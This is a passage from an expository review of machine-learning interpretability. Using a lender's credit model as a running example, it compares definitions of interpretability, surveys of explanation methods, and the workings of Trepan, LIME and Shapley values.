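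Räz identifies four things that reduce interpretability: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves and more interaction between inputs. They do not combine into a single scale, because a small tree may involve several interactions and still be easy to read. The lender's thousand trees make a large model with a lot of interaction, and the interaction is the main problem. If each tree had only one test, and so used only one input, an analyst could add together all the trees that use the same input and plot the total as a curve, which would make the ensemble an additive model. But the lender's trees are five tests deep, so one tree can depend on five inputs at once, and the ensemble cannot be reduced to one curve per input.

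Räz concludes that interpretability has no single form but disagrees with Lipton's suggestion that it is ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof, where different theorems need different methods but people can still check whether a given proof works. The comparison is persuasive for the simple model families he examines, but he concedes that understanding deep networks will take other methods.

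*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) separates a model's form from its scientific content. It defines interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate how a model gets from inputs to outputs, and explainability as the ability to connect that to what scientists already know. For example, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant.

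Similarly, if the lender swapped the card's points for old and new accounts, officers could still work out every score, so the card would be just as interpretable. But it would be much less explainable, because it would contradict what lenders know about borrowers. Rudin would count consistency with such knowledge towards interpretability itself. Gambhir and colleagues also hold that a model cannot be explainable unless people can interpret at least part of it. They are less clear about whether a model's form alone makes it interpretable, since they call interpretability "user-defined" and describe it as a user's ability.

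### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes, "Explanations must be wrong." She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates a black box. She argues that if the imitation matched the black box everywhere, the lender could use it instead, so any imitation worth keeping alongside the black box must differ from it somewhere. Suppose the lender trains a short rule list to imitate its thousand trees, and the two agree on 90% of applicants. For the other 10%, the list explains a decision the lender did not make. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

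Better agreement would not solve the problem, because an imitation can match the original model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score. The news organisation ProPublica analysed it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The lender could make a similar mistake. People with new accounts tend to be young, so a rule list that included applicants' ages might give youth as the reason for a refusal even if the trees never used age.

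The argument works against any model meant to stand in for the whole black box, but a narrower claim can be exactly true. The lender can rerun its trees on the refused applicant's record with her credit use changed from 60% to 45%. If the estimate falls below the 20% cut-off, the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan at 45% with everything else the same. Rudin objects that these counterfactual explanations may not be useful. An applicant might qualify by cutting her debt by $5,000 or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week, and the lender does not know which would be easier for her.

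The lender has both outputs for every applicant, so it can discard the explanations where the rule list and the trees disagree. In the other 90% of cases, it cannot tell from the outputs whether the reasons match, which makes the COMPAS example the more serious objection.

An approximation can still be useful. Rudin accepts that many explanations are useful "summary statistics" of a model's predictions, and mainly wants people to stop calling them explanations. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, goes further and argues that a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are incorrect. How useful an explanation is depends on who is using it, since an auditor can check a lead from the rule list against the trees, but a refused applicant usually has only the note.

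Rudin's alternative would give the applicant a short reason without relying on an imitation of the lender's model. The lender could refuse anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as "at least four accounts that went bad" or "a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts". The list might contain hundreds of conditions, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but any condition the applicant meets is a complete and accurate reason for her refusal.

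### Three premises for an idealised user

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) describe a user and derive from that description what the model must be like. Their user has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to judge how far each concept applies to a case, and limited time or computing power. They posit three premises for a model to be interpretable to this user.

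A concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The theory's test uses changes to a case. If a change makes an apple larger in the user's judgement, it must also raise the model's score for size, though the amount does not matter because units are arbitrary. Formally, let c*(z) be the user's score for case z, c(z) the model's score and g a change. If c*(g(z)) > c*(z) for every case, then c(g(z)) > c(z) must also hold. At the lender, paying down a balance must reduce the model's score for credit use.

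The concepts must also determine the output. Any change g that does not affect the concepts must not affect the prediction, so f(g(z)) = f(z). If a model labels something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background should not change the label.

Finally, the model must combine concepts only in ways the user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions may be precise but still too complex for anyone to follow.

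The premises separate problems that other definitions combine. The card meets all the premises for an officer who knows credit terms. The thousand trees probably meet the first two, since their inputs are familiar facts about borrowers and nothing else affects the estimate, but they fail the third. A network that works from pixels may fail the first. The note fails the second, because the trees may reject only one of two applicants who are both using more than half of their credit.

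Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a mathematical constraint. Developers can measure how far a model falls short of the constraint, add it to training as a penalty, or build it into the model's structure. A penalty makes the model more likely to satisfy the constraint, but only a suitable structure guarantees this, even on inputs unlike the training data. The theory allows for other users with other premises, much as changing Euclid's postulates produces a different geometry. But the mathematics cannot show that real loan officers resemble the idealised user. That would take experiments of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Miller's applicant, who makes an unspoken comparison to a neighbour, does not closely resemble that user.

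### Asking for something else

Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right goal. *Against Interpretability* argues that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and have mistaken one possible solution for the problem. A lender worried about discrimination could compare estimated risks with actual defaults in each group of past borrowers, without examining the trees in its model.

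Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. *Against Interpretability* compares describing an input's path through a neural network to a person answering a question about their opinion with "an account of how their neurons are firing". A complete trace of the trees' comparisons would likewise show what produced a refusal but not whether the refusal was right.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) similarly argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. *Justifiability and AI* compares this kind of justification to an appeal court's review. Reasons worked out afterwards are acceptable because they are meant to show that the decision was right, not to report what caused it.

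But the lender might have good grounds to refuse an applicant and still have refused her because of her race. When the legality of a decision depends on whether race played a part, a sound justification of the outcome cannot replace an explanation of what caused it.

Krishnan's approach also requires somebody to state the goal and test for it, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend explanations for cases where nobody can. The lender can compare the groups it has thought of, but it might never think to test for a bias against people who recently moved house. An officer who saw "moved in the past year: 2 points" on the card would notice it. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability, and its use in finding problems nobody thought to test for is a good reason to keep it.

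### Agreements and conflicts

Applied strictly, the definitions give different verdicts on the lender's second option:

| Account | The thousand trees | The note to each refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Not understandable without help | Counts if people pass a suitable test with it |
| Miller | An observer cannot follow the cause | Counts if it answers the applicant's real question |
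| Rudin | Slightly interpretable at best | At most a useful summary |
| Räz (*ML interpretability*) | Low on a graded scale | Does not convey the function as a whole |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Low because of their size | Counts as far as it helps people approximate the model |
| Barbiero and colleagues | Fail the third premise | Fails the second premise |

Most of these authors agree that interpretability depends on the user or the subject, and that a model becomes harder to understand as it grows. They also agree that accuracy on held-out data does not measure interpretability.

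Some conflicts between these accounts arise because they serve different people. Räz's global understanding suits an auditor who has to examine the whole model, while Miller's contrasts suit an applicant who has to understand one refusal. The lender could satisfy both people with the card, or with the trees if it used a separate method for each.

The accounts disagree more fundamentally about what interpretability is a property of. Rudin and Räz attribute it to models, while Zerilli (2022) attributes it to explanations rather than the system. On Zerilli's view, the lender could make its decisions interpretable by writing better notes, without changing the trees. Rudin's view rules this out no matter how well applicants understood the notes, because the trees would still be a black box.

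## Literature surveys: Guidotti and colleagues (2018) and their successors

A lender that has decided what it means by interpretability still has to choose a method, and by 2018 researchers had published dozens of them. These researchers worked in separate communities, and most built methods for one type of model or one application. According to Guidotti and colleagues, machine-learning researchers mostly described how black boxes work, while data-mining researchers tried to explain decisions even without understanding the model. The 2018 survey classifies both kinds of work together so that readers can find methods that fit their case.

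### How the 2018 survey sorts methods

Guidotti and colleagues give each method four labels: the problem it solves, the form of explanation it produces, the type of black box it can explain, and the type of data that black box works on. The explanation might be a decision tree, a set of rules, a list of inputs with their importance, a picture with the decisive areas highlighted, a plot, or a typical past case. The black boxes are mainly tree ensembles, neural networks, and support vector machines (which classify cases by finding a boundary between groups). The data are tables, images, or text.

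The lender's thousand trees are an ensemble that works on a table of credit records. A lender that wants one readable decision tree describing the whole ensemble can choose from seven methods the survey lists under that combination of labels. The survey does not show which is best, because Guidotti and colleagues compared the papers' descriptions of the methods without running them.

Guidotti and colleagues motivate their survey with cases in which people had reason to distrust a model. In one study of 500,000 credit records, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. Guidotti and colleagues infer that the three scoring systems either have different, undisclosed biases or are highly arbitrary, although the companies may have held different records on the same people. Another case they give is a military classifier that was supposed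 to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to tell overcast photographs from sunny ones. They reported this as fact in their preprint but added in the journal version that the story may be hypothetical.

### Time, expertise and size

Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision-maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. They list three dimensions that affect how interpretable a model is: scope, which can be global or local, the time available to the user, and the user's expertise. Someone responding to a disaster with little time needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer may prefer a longer and more complete one.

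Only a few of the surveyed papers considered who would read the explanation, and only a few measured how long people took to understand one. Most of the papers that dealt with complexity used size as a proxy for it, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, the depth of a tree or the number of conditions in a set of rules.

A model's size is easy to count, but it is hard to judge from that count how understandable the model is. One group covered by the survey cut its decision trees to a depth of between 6 and 11 tests to keep them understandable. A full tree has 64 leaves at a depth of 6 and 2,048 at a depth of 11, and few people could understand the larger one.

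The complexity of an ordered rule list is also hard to measure. Suppose the lender uses a list of 20 one-condition rules and applies the first rule that fits. If half the applicants fit the first rule and the rest fit only the last, the average applicant needs 10.5 checks. Guidotti and colleagues consider this average a fairer measure than the total number of conditions, but they add that it measures the explanations more than the list. It also does not reflect that readers cannot interpret rule 20 on its own, because it applies only when the first 19 have failed. Lipton faced the same ambiguity when he allowed for two versions of simulatability.

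### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues organise their survey by the problem each method addresses. They write b for the black box, c for a predictor that people can understand, x for one record and X for a set of records.

| Problem | What the analyst has | What the analyst wants | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and X | An understandable imitation of the whole model, c = f(b, X) | One decision tree that imitates the thousand trees |
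| Outcome explanation | b and x | An understandable imitation near one case, c = f(b, x) | The reason for one applicant's refusal |
| Model inspection | b and X | A picture or text showing some property of the model, r = f(b, X) | A plot of estimated risk against credit use |
| Transparent box design | Past records with known outcomes | An understandable c learned directly from them | The five-line scorecard |

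To solve the model explanation problem, an auditor could run many records through the thousand trees and train a single tree on the resulting predictions instead of on what the borrowers did. The records do not have to belong to real people, so she can make up as many as she needs. Guidotti and colleagues call this reverse engineering, and most of the methods they cover use it.

In the definition's second step, a procedure ε turns the imitation into an explanation for a particular reader: E = ε(c, X). The auditor might keep the whole tree and give the lender's managers a ranking of the inputs. Errors can enter at either step. The tree may imitate the ensemble badly, and even if the imitation is good, the ranking may not show that credit use matters mainly for people with new accounts.

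Outcome explanation has to account for only one decision. The analyst can invent applicants who resemble the refused one, see how the thousand trees rate them and fit a small tree to the results. The path her record takes through the small tree is the explanation, and it need not hold for anyone else. Inspection can show how a model behaves without imitating it. For example, a plot could show that estimated risk climbs steeply once credit use passes 50%, without showing anything about the other inputs. In transparent box design, the scorecard makes the decisions itself, so there is no black box to explain.

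The outcome definition is too narrow for some of the methods it is meant to cover because it requires a local predictor c. Of the 22 methods the survey lists under this problem, 12 produce a saliency mask, which highlights part of a picture or text. Guidotti and colleagues treat the mask as the predictor, although it does not predict anything. Counterfactual explanations do not need c either, since they come from rerunning the black box on a changed record.

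The boundaries between problems are also unclear. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that some methods could go under either outcome explanation or inspection, and they list two methods under both. They classed Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions of images from a network's internal activity as transparent design in the preprint, but as inspection in the journal version.

Whether a method needs access to the model's internals matters more to an outsider. Some methods only send records to the black box and read its outputs, so they work on any model. Others use its internal structure, for example by measuring how much the trees in an ensemble differ from one another. If the lender buys its scores from a company that keeps the model secret, its auditor can use only the first kind. Several methods that their inventors presented as tools for neural networks only query the network, so they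 would work equally well on the thousand trees.

### Fidelity and accuracy

An imitation of a black box can be judged by its accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which its prediction matches what happened, and fidelity is the share on which its prediction matches the black box's.

Suppose the auditor tests both models on 100 past borrowers, with default and repayment as the only possible predictions. The thousand trees predict the correct outcome for 90 borrowers. Her single tree gives a different prediction from theirs for 8 of the 100, and the thousand trees are correct for 6 of those 8.

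| | Single tree agrees | Single tree disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand trees right | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Thousand trees wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The single tree's fidelity is 92%. Because there are only two possible predictions, the tree is right whenever it disagrees with a mistaken prediction by the ensemble, and wrong whenever it disagrees with a correct one. It shares the ensemble's correct prediction for 84 borrowers and avoids its mistake for 2 more, so its accuracy is 86%. In 8 cases it copies the ensemble's mistake, which raises its fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

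Neither number determines the other. If the ensemble had been right in all 8 disputed cases, the single tree's fidelity would still be 92% but its accuracy would be 82%. If the ensemble had been wrong in all 8, the single tree's accuracy would be 98%, higher than the ensemble's. An auditor studying the ensemble wants high fidelity, because the single tree should reproduce the ensemble's mistakes too. A lender considering replacing the ensemble with the single tree should look at accuracy.

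The auditor can calculate fidelity without knowing any outcomes, so she can include refused applicants, whose repayment nobody will ever observe. But fidelity can mislead in the same way as accuracy. If the ensemble approves 92 of 100 applicants, a rule that approves everyone has a fidelity of 92% and explains none of the refusals. Guidotti and colleagues note that finer measures, such as recall, can also be used for fidelity. Recall here would be the share of applicants refused by the ensemble whom the imitation also refuses, which is zero for the rule that approves everyone.

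### What the tables contain

The survey has one main table for each problem. Counting their entries by type of data gives the following:

| Problem | Tables | Images | Text | Any data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Outcome explanation | 6 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 22 |
| Model inspection | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Transparent box design | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
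| Total | 49 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 77 |

Three methods appear under two problems each, so there are 74 distinct methods. Nearly all the methods for imitating a whole model, or for building a transparent one, work on tabular data. This makes sense because 19 of the 25 imitations are trees or rules, which are made up of tests on individual features. People can understand a test such as "credit use over 50%", but a test on the brightness of one pixel means nothing to them. Researchers who worked on images mostly explained one classification at a time or examined the network's parts.

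The methods' dates suggest that interest shifted from explaining whole models to explaining single outcomes. Of the 25 whole-model methods, 17 are from before 2014, compared with only 4 of the 22 single-outcome methods. Guidotti and colleagues also observe that explaining single outcomes, or local explanation, was becoming the most studied problem.

The counts are weak evidence of how common each kind of work was, though, because Guidotti and colleagues do not say how they searched for papers or chose which to include. Their preprint has 54 entries, with only 7 under outcome explanation. The journal version adds 15 under that heading, but 13 of those date from 2017 or earlier, so the increase came mostly from finding older papers rather than from growth in the field. A survey compiled this way can prove that a kind of method exists, but is much less able to prove that one is missing. For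 example, Guidotti and colleagues wrote in the preprint that nobody had run real experiments on the time people need to understand an explanation, but in the journal version they cite two papers that had.

### No agreed idea of an explanation

After classifying these methods, Guidotti and colleagues conclude that "there is no agreement on what an explanation is". Some researchers offer a set of rules, others a tree and others a typical example, and they do not agree on which properties an explanation should have. Guidotti and colleagues suggest soundness, completeness, compactness and comprehensibility. They also consider it fundamental to measure how comprehensible an explanation is to people, but report that no work seriously addresses how to do so.

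This second finding limits the classification's usefulness. A reader can learn from it that a method produces rules, and perhaps how faithfully those rules imitate the black box, but not whether anyone understands them. The survey follows common practice in treating decision trees, rules and linear models as interpretable, provided they are small enough for a person to understand.

The other gaps concern what the analyst knows about the black box and how freely she can query it. All the methods assume that she knows every input it uses. If the lender's supplier adds data on where applicants shop without saying so, an auditor who varies only the credit file will not see the effect of that data. Her single tree might attribute it to the age of the oldest account, if people with new accounts shop in different places. Guidotti and colleagues also found too little work to discuss on cases where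 the analyst cannot query the black box freely and has only a fixed set of past decisions. Applicants and journalists are often in that position.

### Later surveys of methods

Members of the same group published a successor, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). It sorts methods by data type and then by the kind of explanation the user receives. For tabular data, this can be a number for each input, a rule, a typical case or a counterfactual. The 2018 survey had no separate category for counterfactuals, which appeared only as part of one method's output. Bodria and colleagues concentrate on methods published since 2018 that come with usable software, and they run many of them on the same data.

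Bodria and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a boosted ensemble on a public set of German credit records, then used LIME to explain each model's prediction for the same applicant. Both predictions were correct, but the explanations picked out different inputs as important, a difference that a classification of methods could not have shown. This may not be an error in LIME, since two models can reach the same answer by relying on different inputs.

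In another example, they trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then applied two methods that divide a prediction into contributions from each input. For the same prediction, one method showed the person's sex raising the estimate and the other showed it lowering the estimate. A compliance officer looking for discrimination would draw opposite conclusions from the two charts. The methods measure slightly different things about the model, so both charts could be correct, but the officer would need to know which measurement she was looking for.

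Bodria and colleagues also describe measures for explanations that make no predictions of their own and therefore have no fidelity in the 2018 sense. To measure faithfulness, an analyst removes the supposedly important inputs one at a time and checks whether the model's performance falls most when the most important ones go. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1. To measure stability, she compares the explanation e of a case x with the explanations e′ of similar cases x′:

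L = the largest value of (distance between e and e′) / (distance between x and x′)

If two applicants' records are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 5. If the explanations are 0.05 apart, the ratio is 0.5. In the formula that Bodria and colleagues give, a higher ratio means that explanations change more between similar applicants, so a lender that uses this measure should look for a low value, although Bodria and colleagues write that a higher one is better.

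Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 surveys, most from 2019 or later, and described over 50 in detail. They report their search terms and how they screened the results, which makes their selection easier to judge than that of the 2018 survey. Their classification follows the order in which someone would build an explanation system, starting with the task and how interpretable the model already is, then the properties of the explanation method, and finally the measures for evaluating it. Evaluation is therefore one of three main branches, whereas in the 2018 survey it was mostly a list of things researchers had yet to do.

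Terminology still varied between surveys. Guidotti and colleagues use "comprehensibility" to mean interpretability, whereas Schwalbe and Finzel also require a comprehensible system to be interactive, so that a person can explore its reasoning step by step or correct it. By that standard, a printed scorecard would be interpretable but not comprehensible. Schwalbe and Finzel also found that each of the more detailed earlier collections included aspects that the others lacked.

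Schwalbe and Finzel's description of the 2018 survey leaves out most of its contents. They describe it as covering methods that work on any model and on tabular data, but 18 of its 77 entries are for images, and only 20 of the 67 that deal with a black box are labelled as working on any type of black box.

### How many researchers test their explanations

Whether people understand the explanations was an open question in 2018, and later reviewers counted how often researchers had tested it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers and grouped their tests under 12 properties of a good explanation, called the Co-12. No single test covers all 12, so they recommend combining several. According to Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, the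 review found that of about 300 papers from leading conferences, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that look plausible, and one in five tested the method with users.

Researchers have used the Co-12 in work such as *EXCODER* (2026), which concerns the classification of time series, a kind of data the 2018 survey hardly covers. Its tests include checking whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly and whether different explanation methods agree. Agreement is only limited reassurance, because two methods can share a flaw. None of these tests involves a person, so an explanation could pass them all and still confuse its reader.

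Suh and colleagues put the share of papers with human tests far below one in five. They searched the publication database Scopus and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mention explainable AI or a similar term. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 (54%) reported some kind of study with people. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

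The 0.7% is best read as a lower limit. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and the search phrases would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". The larger set also includes papers that would not need a test on people, such as those in which scientists use an explanation to discover something that other experts can check directly. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. The count by Nauta and colleagues is higher than that, though it covers a different set of papers. Both counts indicate that most researchers do not test their explanations on people, but the exact share who do remains uncertain.

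Nearly half of the 237 papers used language about testing with people but reported no such test. Some researchers claimed that their model was explainable by design and so needed no such test, an exemption that Chen and colleagues reject. Others compared their explanations with human-labelled data but did not show them to anyone.

Many of the tests that did take place were limited. Thirteen papers do not report how many people took part, and some tests relied on only two or three experts. Many tests measured little more than whether participants found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Miller and two colleagues complained in 2017 that none of 23 papers at a workshop on explainable AI tested anything on people. Suh and colleagues found that 11 papers in their set cite this complaint, and 5 of those 11 contain no human test either.

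### Language models and internal mechanisms

The four problems still describe the lender's choices well, but they fit language models less easily. In the 2018 notation, b gives each record one of a fixed set of labels, so an analyst can count how often an imitation gives the same label. A language model writes text, so the analyst must first decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. When the model explains its own answer, the analyst has no separate predictor c whose fidelity can be measured.

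Research on the internal mechanisms of language models fits best under inspection, which Guidotti and colleagues define broadly enough to include finding the parts of a network responsible for a decision. One of their two entries on text is an early example, a 2017 paper in which Radford and colleagues found a single unit in a neural network that distinguished positive from negative texts about as well as strong existing methods.

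Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss a more recent tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each unit will correspond to one concept. If it does, they can strengthen or weaken the unit and see how the model's behaviour changes.

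In the formula r = f(b, X), the result of an inspection depends on the records X as well as on the model. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to find a unit associated with refusing requests. When they gave the same model ordinary web text, the unit no longer indicated refusal. Similarly, a plot that the lender makes from homeowners' records may not hold for tenants.

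Lee and colleagues identify three common faults in claims about such units. Changing one unit often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several units may seem to control the same behaviour. They illustrate a related ambiguity with a model that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the examples researchers studied, all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. A unit that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form could then represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Researchers could tell which it represents only by testing examples that separate the two, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

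*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* is a position paper, so its examples show that these faults occur but not how often. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* reports a lack of consensus on quality, similar to what Guidotti and colleagues found eight years earlier for a different set of methods.

Lee and colleagues want claims about mechanisms to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures, partly because developers hope to use them for repairs. They cite a system for reading knee X-rays that first identifies medical concepts and then bases its prediction on them. Its performance improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts. They also cite developers who used a sparse autoencoder to strengthen a model's features related to regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, after which the model handled them better. The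 four problems that Guidotti and colleagues defined in 2018 do not include repair, and each is solved once somebody has an explanation or a transparent model. Repair tests whether an explanation is correct and not just plausible, because a developer who has misidentified the cause of a fault is unlikely to fix it reliably by changing that part of the model.

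## How the main explanation methods work

Most methods for explaining a finished model work by running it on invented cases and summarising its outputs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) points out that such methods therefore share many weaknesses. A lender, for example, can run any number of invented applicants through a model made of a thousand decision trees, but somebody has to choose what those applicants look like, and that choice can change the explanation a great deal. Rule lists, small trees and other transparent models avoid this problem because people can read them directly.

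### Trepan: one tree for the whole model

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm has a fixed set of past cases and runs short of them as the tree gets deeper. If it starts with 3,200 borrowers, five even splits leave only 100 at each node (a point in the tree that holds a test or an answer). Trepan can always ask the network about more cases. It works as follows:

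1. Run the training cases through the network and replace their true outcomes with the network's answers.
2. Pick the node where a further split could do most to improve the tree's fidelity to the network.
3. Collect at least 1,000 cases that would reach that node, inventing some if there are too few real ones, and get the network's answer for each.
4. Split the node with the test that best separates those answers.
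5. Turn a new node into a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same answer to nearly every case there. Otherwise, put it in the queue for splitting.
6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit.

To choose a node n in step 2, Trepan calculates

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node. A node that 40% of applicants reach, with a fidelity of 90%, gets 0.04. One that only 10% reach, with a fidelity of 50%, gets 0.05, so Trepan splits it first.

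Trepan gives the user a decision tree whose tests may combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three: a new account, heavy credit use, three recent applications". These tests keep the tree short, although each one takes longer to read. On data about protein-coding DNA, trees grown by C4.5, a conventional algorithm, averaged 155 tests. Trepan's trees averaged 10 tests, with 36 conditions in total across those tests.

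Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four datasets, limiting each tree to 15 tests. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of held-out cases. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time and Trepan's tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a C4.5 tree trained directly on patient data. So a decision tree trained to imitate a network can predict better than one trained without it.

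The size limit has the most visible effect, because a larger tree can follow the network more closely but is harder to read. The invented cases also affect the result, because Trepan draws each input separately from its distribution in the training data, subject only to the tests above the node. It can produce a 20-year-old applicant whose oldest account is 25 years old, and may use some of its 15 tests to imitate the network's outputs for applicants who could not exist.

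### LIME: a linear model around one case

A short tree has to leave out a lot of what a thousand trees do. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed imitating the model only in the neighbourhood of one case, where a simple formula has a better chance of fitting. To explain how a classifier labelled a particular message, their method, LIME, goes through these steps:

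1. List the words in the message and treat each one as a switch that can be on or off.
2. Make thousands of variants by deleting words at random.
3. Get the classifier's probability for each variant.
4. Give each variant z a weight according to its distance D from the original message x, such as π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
5. Select at most K words and fit a linear model g to the classifier's probabilities f, so that close variants count most.

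Step 5 amounts to the following, where z′ is the list of switches that are on in variant z:

minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², using no more than K words

The user sees a bar chart of up to K words, in which each bar points towards one of the two labels. For images, each switch turns a patch of similar pixels grey. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining one prediction on a laptop took less than three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variants, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

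"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, demonstrates the method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. For one message, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. As with Lipton's orange basketballs, no one could have detected the problem from the held-out score.

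The width σ determines how far the neighbourhood extends, and it can change whether a feature gets any weight in the explanation. Suppose the lender's trees estimate a risk of 27% for an applicant using 60% of her available credit, but would estimate 15% if she used half or less. If σ is so small that only variants between 55% and 65% count, they all have a risk of 27%, and LIME gives credit use a weight of zero. A larger σ includes variants below 50%, so credit use gets a positive weight. Both linear models fit their own neighbourhoods, but only the wider one would show the applicant that using less credit could lower her estimated risk.

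LIME also cannot report anything its switches do not represent. If a model labels all sepia-toned pictures "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the tone was responsible. Because the variants are random, a second run may also produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. A lender can at least repeat the run several times and check whether the same inputs rank highest.

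### Shapley values and SHAP: dividing up a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning, they divide a prediction among the model's inputs. They add up to the prediction, which LIME's weights need not do, and this is one reason they appeal to people who have to account for a score.

Take a score that depends on two yes-or-no facts, A for a new account and B for heavy credit use:

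score = 0.1 + 0.3A + 0.2B + 0.2AB

An applicant with neither gets 0.1 and an applicant with both gets 0.8, so there is a difference of 0.7 to divide. The last term makes this awkward, because it adds 0.2 only when both facts are true. If A changes from 0 to 1 first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and B then raises it to 0.8. If B changes first, the score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and A then raises it to 0.8. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

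| Order | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|
| A changes first | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B changes first | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The shares add up to 0.7, and each includes half of the joint 0.2. A reader who sees only "0.4 and 0.3" cannot tell that there was a joint effect. Molnar and colleagues list this as a general weakness of LIME and Shapley values.

For a set F of |F| inputs, the share of input i is

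φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The last bracket is the change in the prediction from adding i to S, and the fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are ½, as in the table.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. Guidotti and colleagues left SHAP out of their tables in 2018, although it became one of the most widely used explanation methods. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction by adding up one number per input, and proved that only Shapley values do so while meeting three conditions:

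- *Local accuracy*: the numbers add up to the prediction, counting from a starting value.
- *Missingness*: an absent input gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall.

The proof assumes that f(S) is already defined. A model trained on 19 inputs cannot run on only 7, so the analyst has to choose how to fill in the other 12. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the uniqueness result leaves this choice open and that the choice matters.

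Suppose a model puts risk at 0.4 for people with new accounts and 0.1 for everyone else, and ignores age. Half of the applicants have new accounts, and these are exactly the applicants under 25. The average risk is 0.25, so for a young applicant with a new account there is a difference of 0.15 to explain. The analyst can fill in a missing input in two ways:

| How the analyst fills in a missing input | Share for new account | Share for youth |
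|---|---|---|
| With values from applicants in general | 0.15 | 0 |
| With values from applicants who match her on the known inputs | 0.075 | 0.075 |

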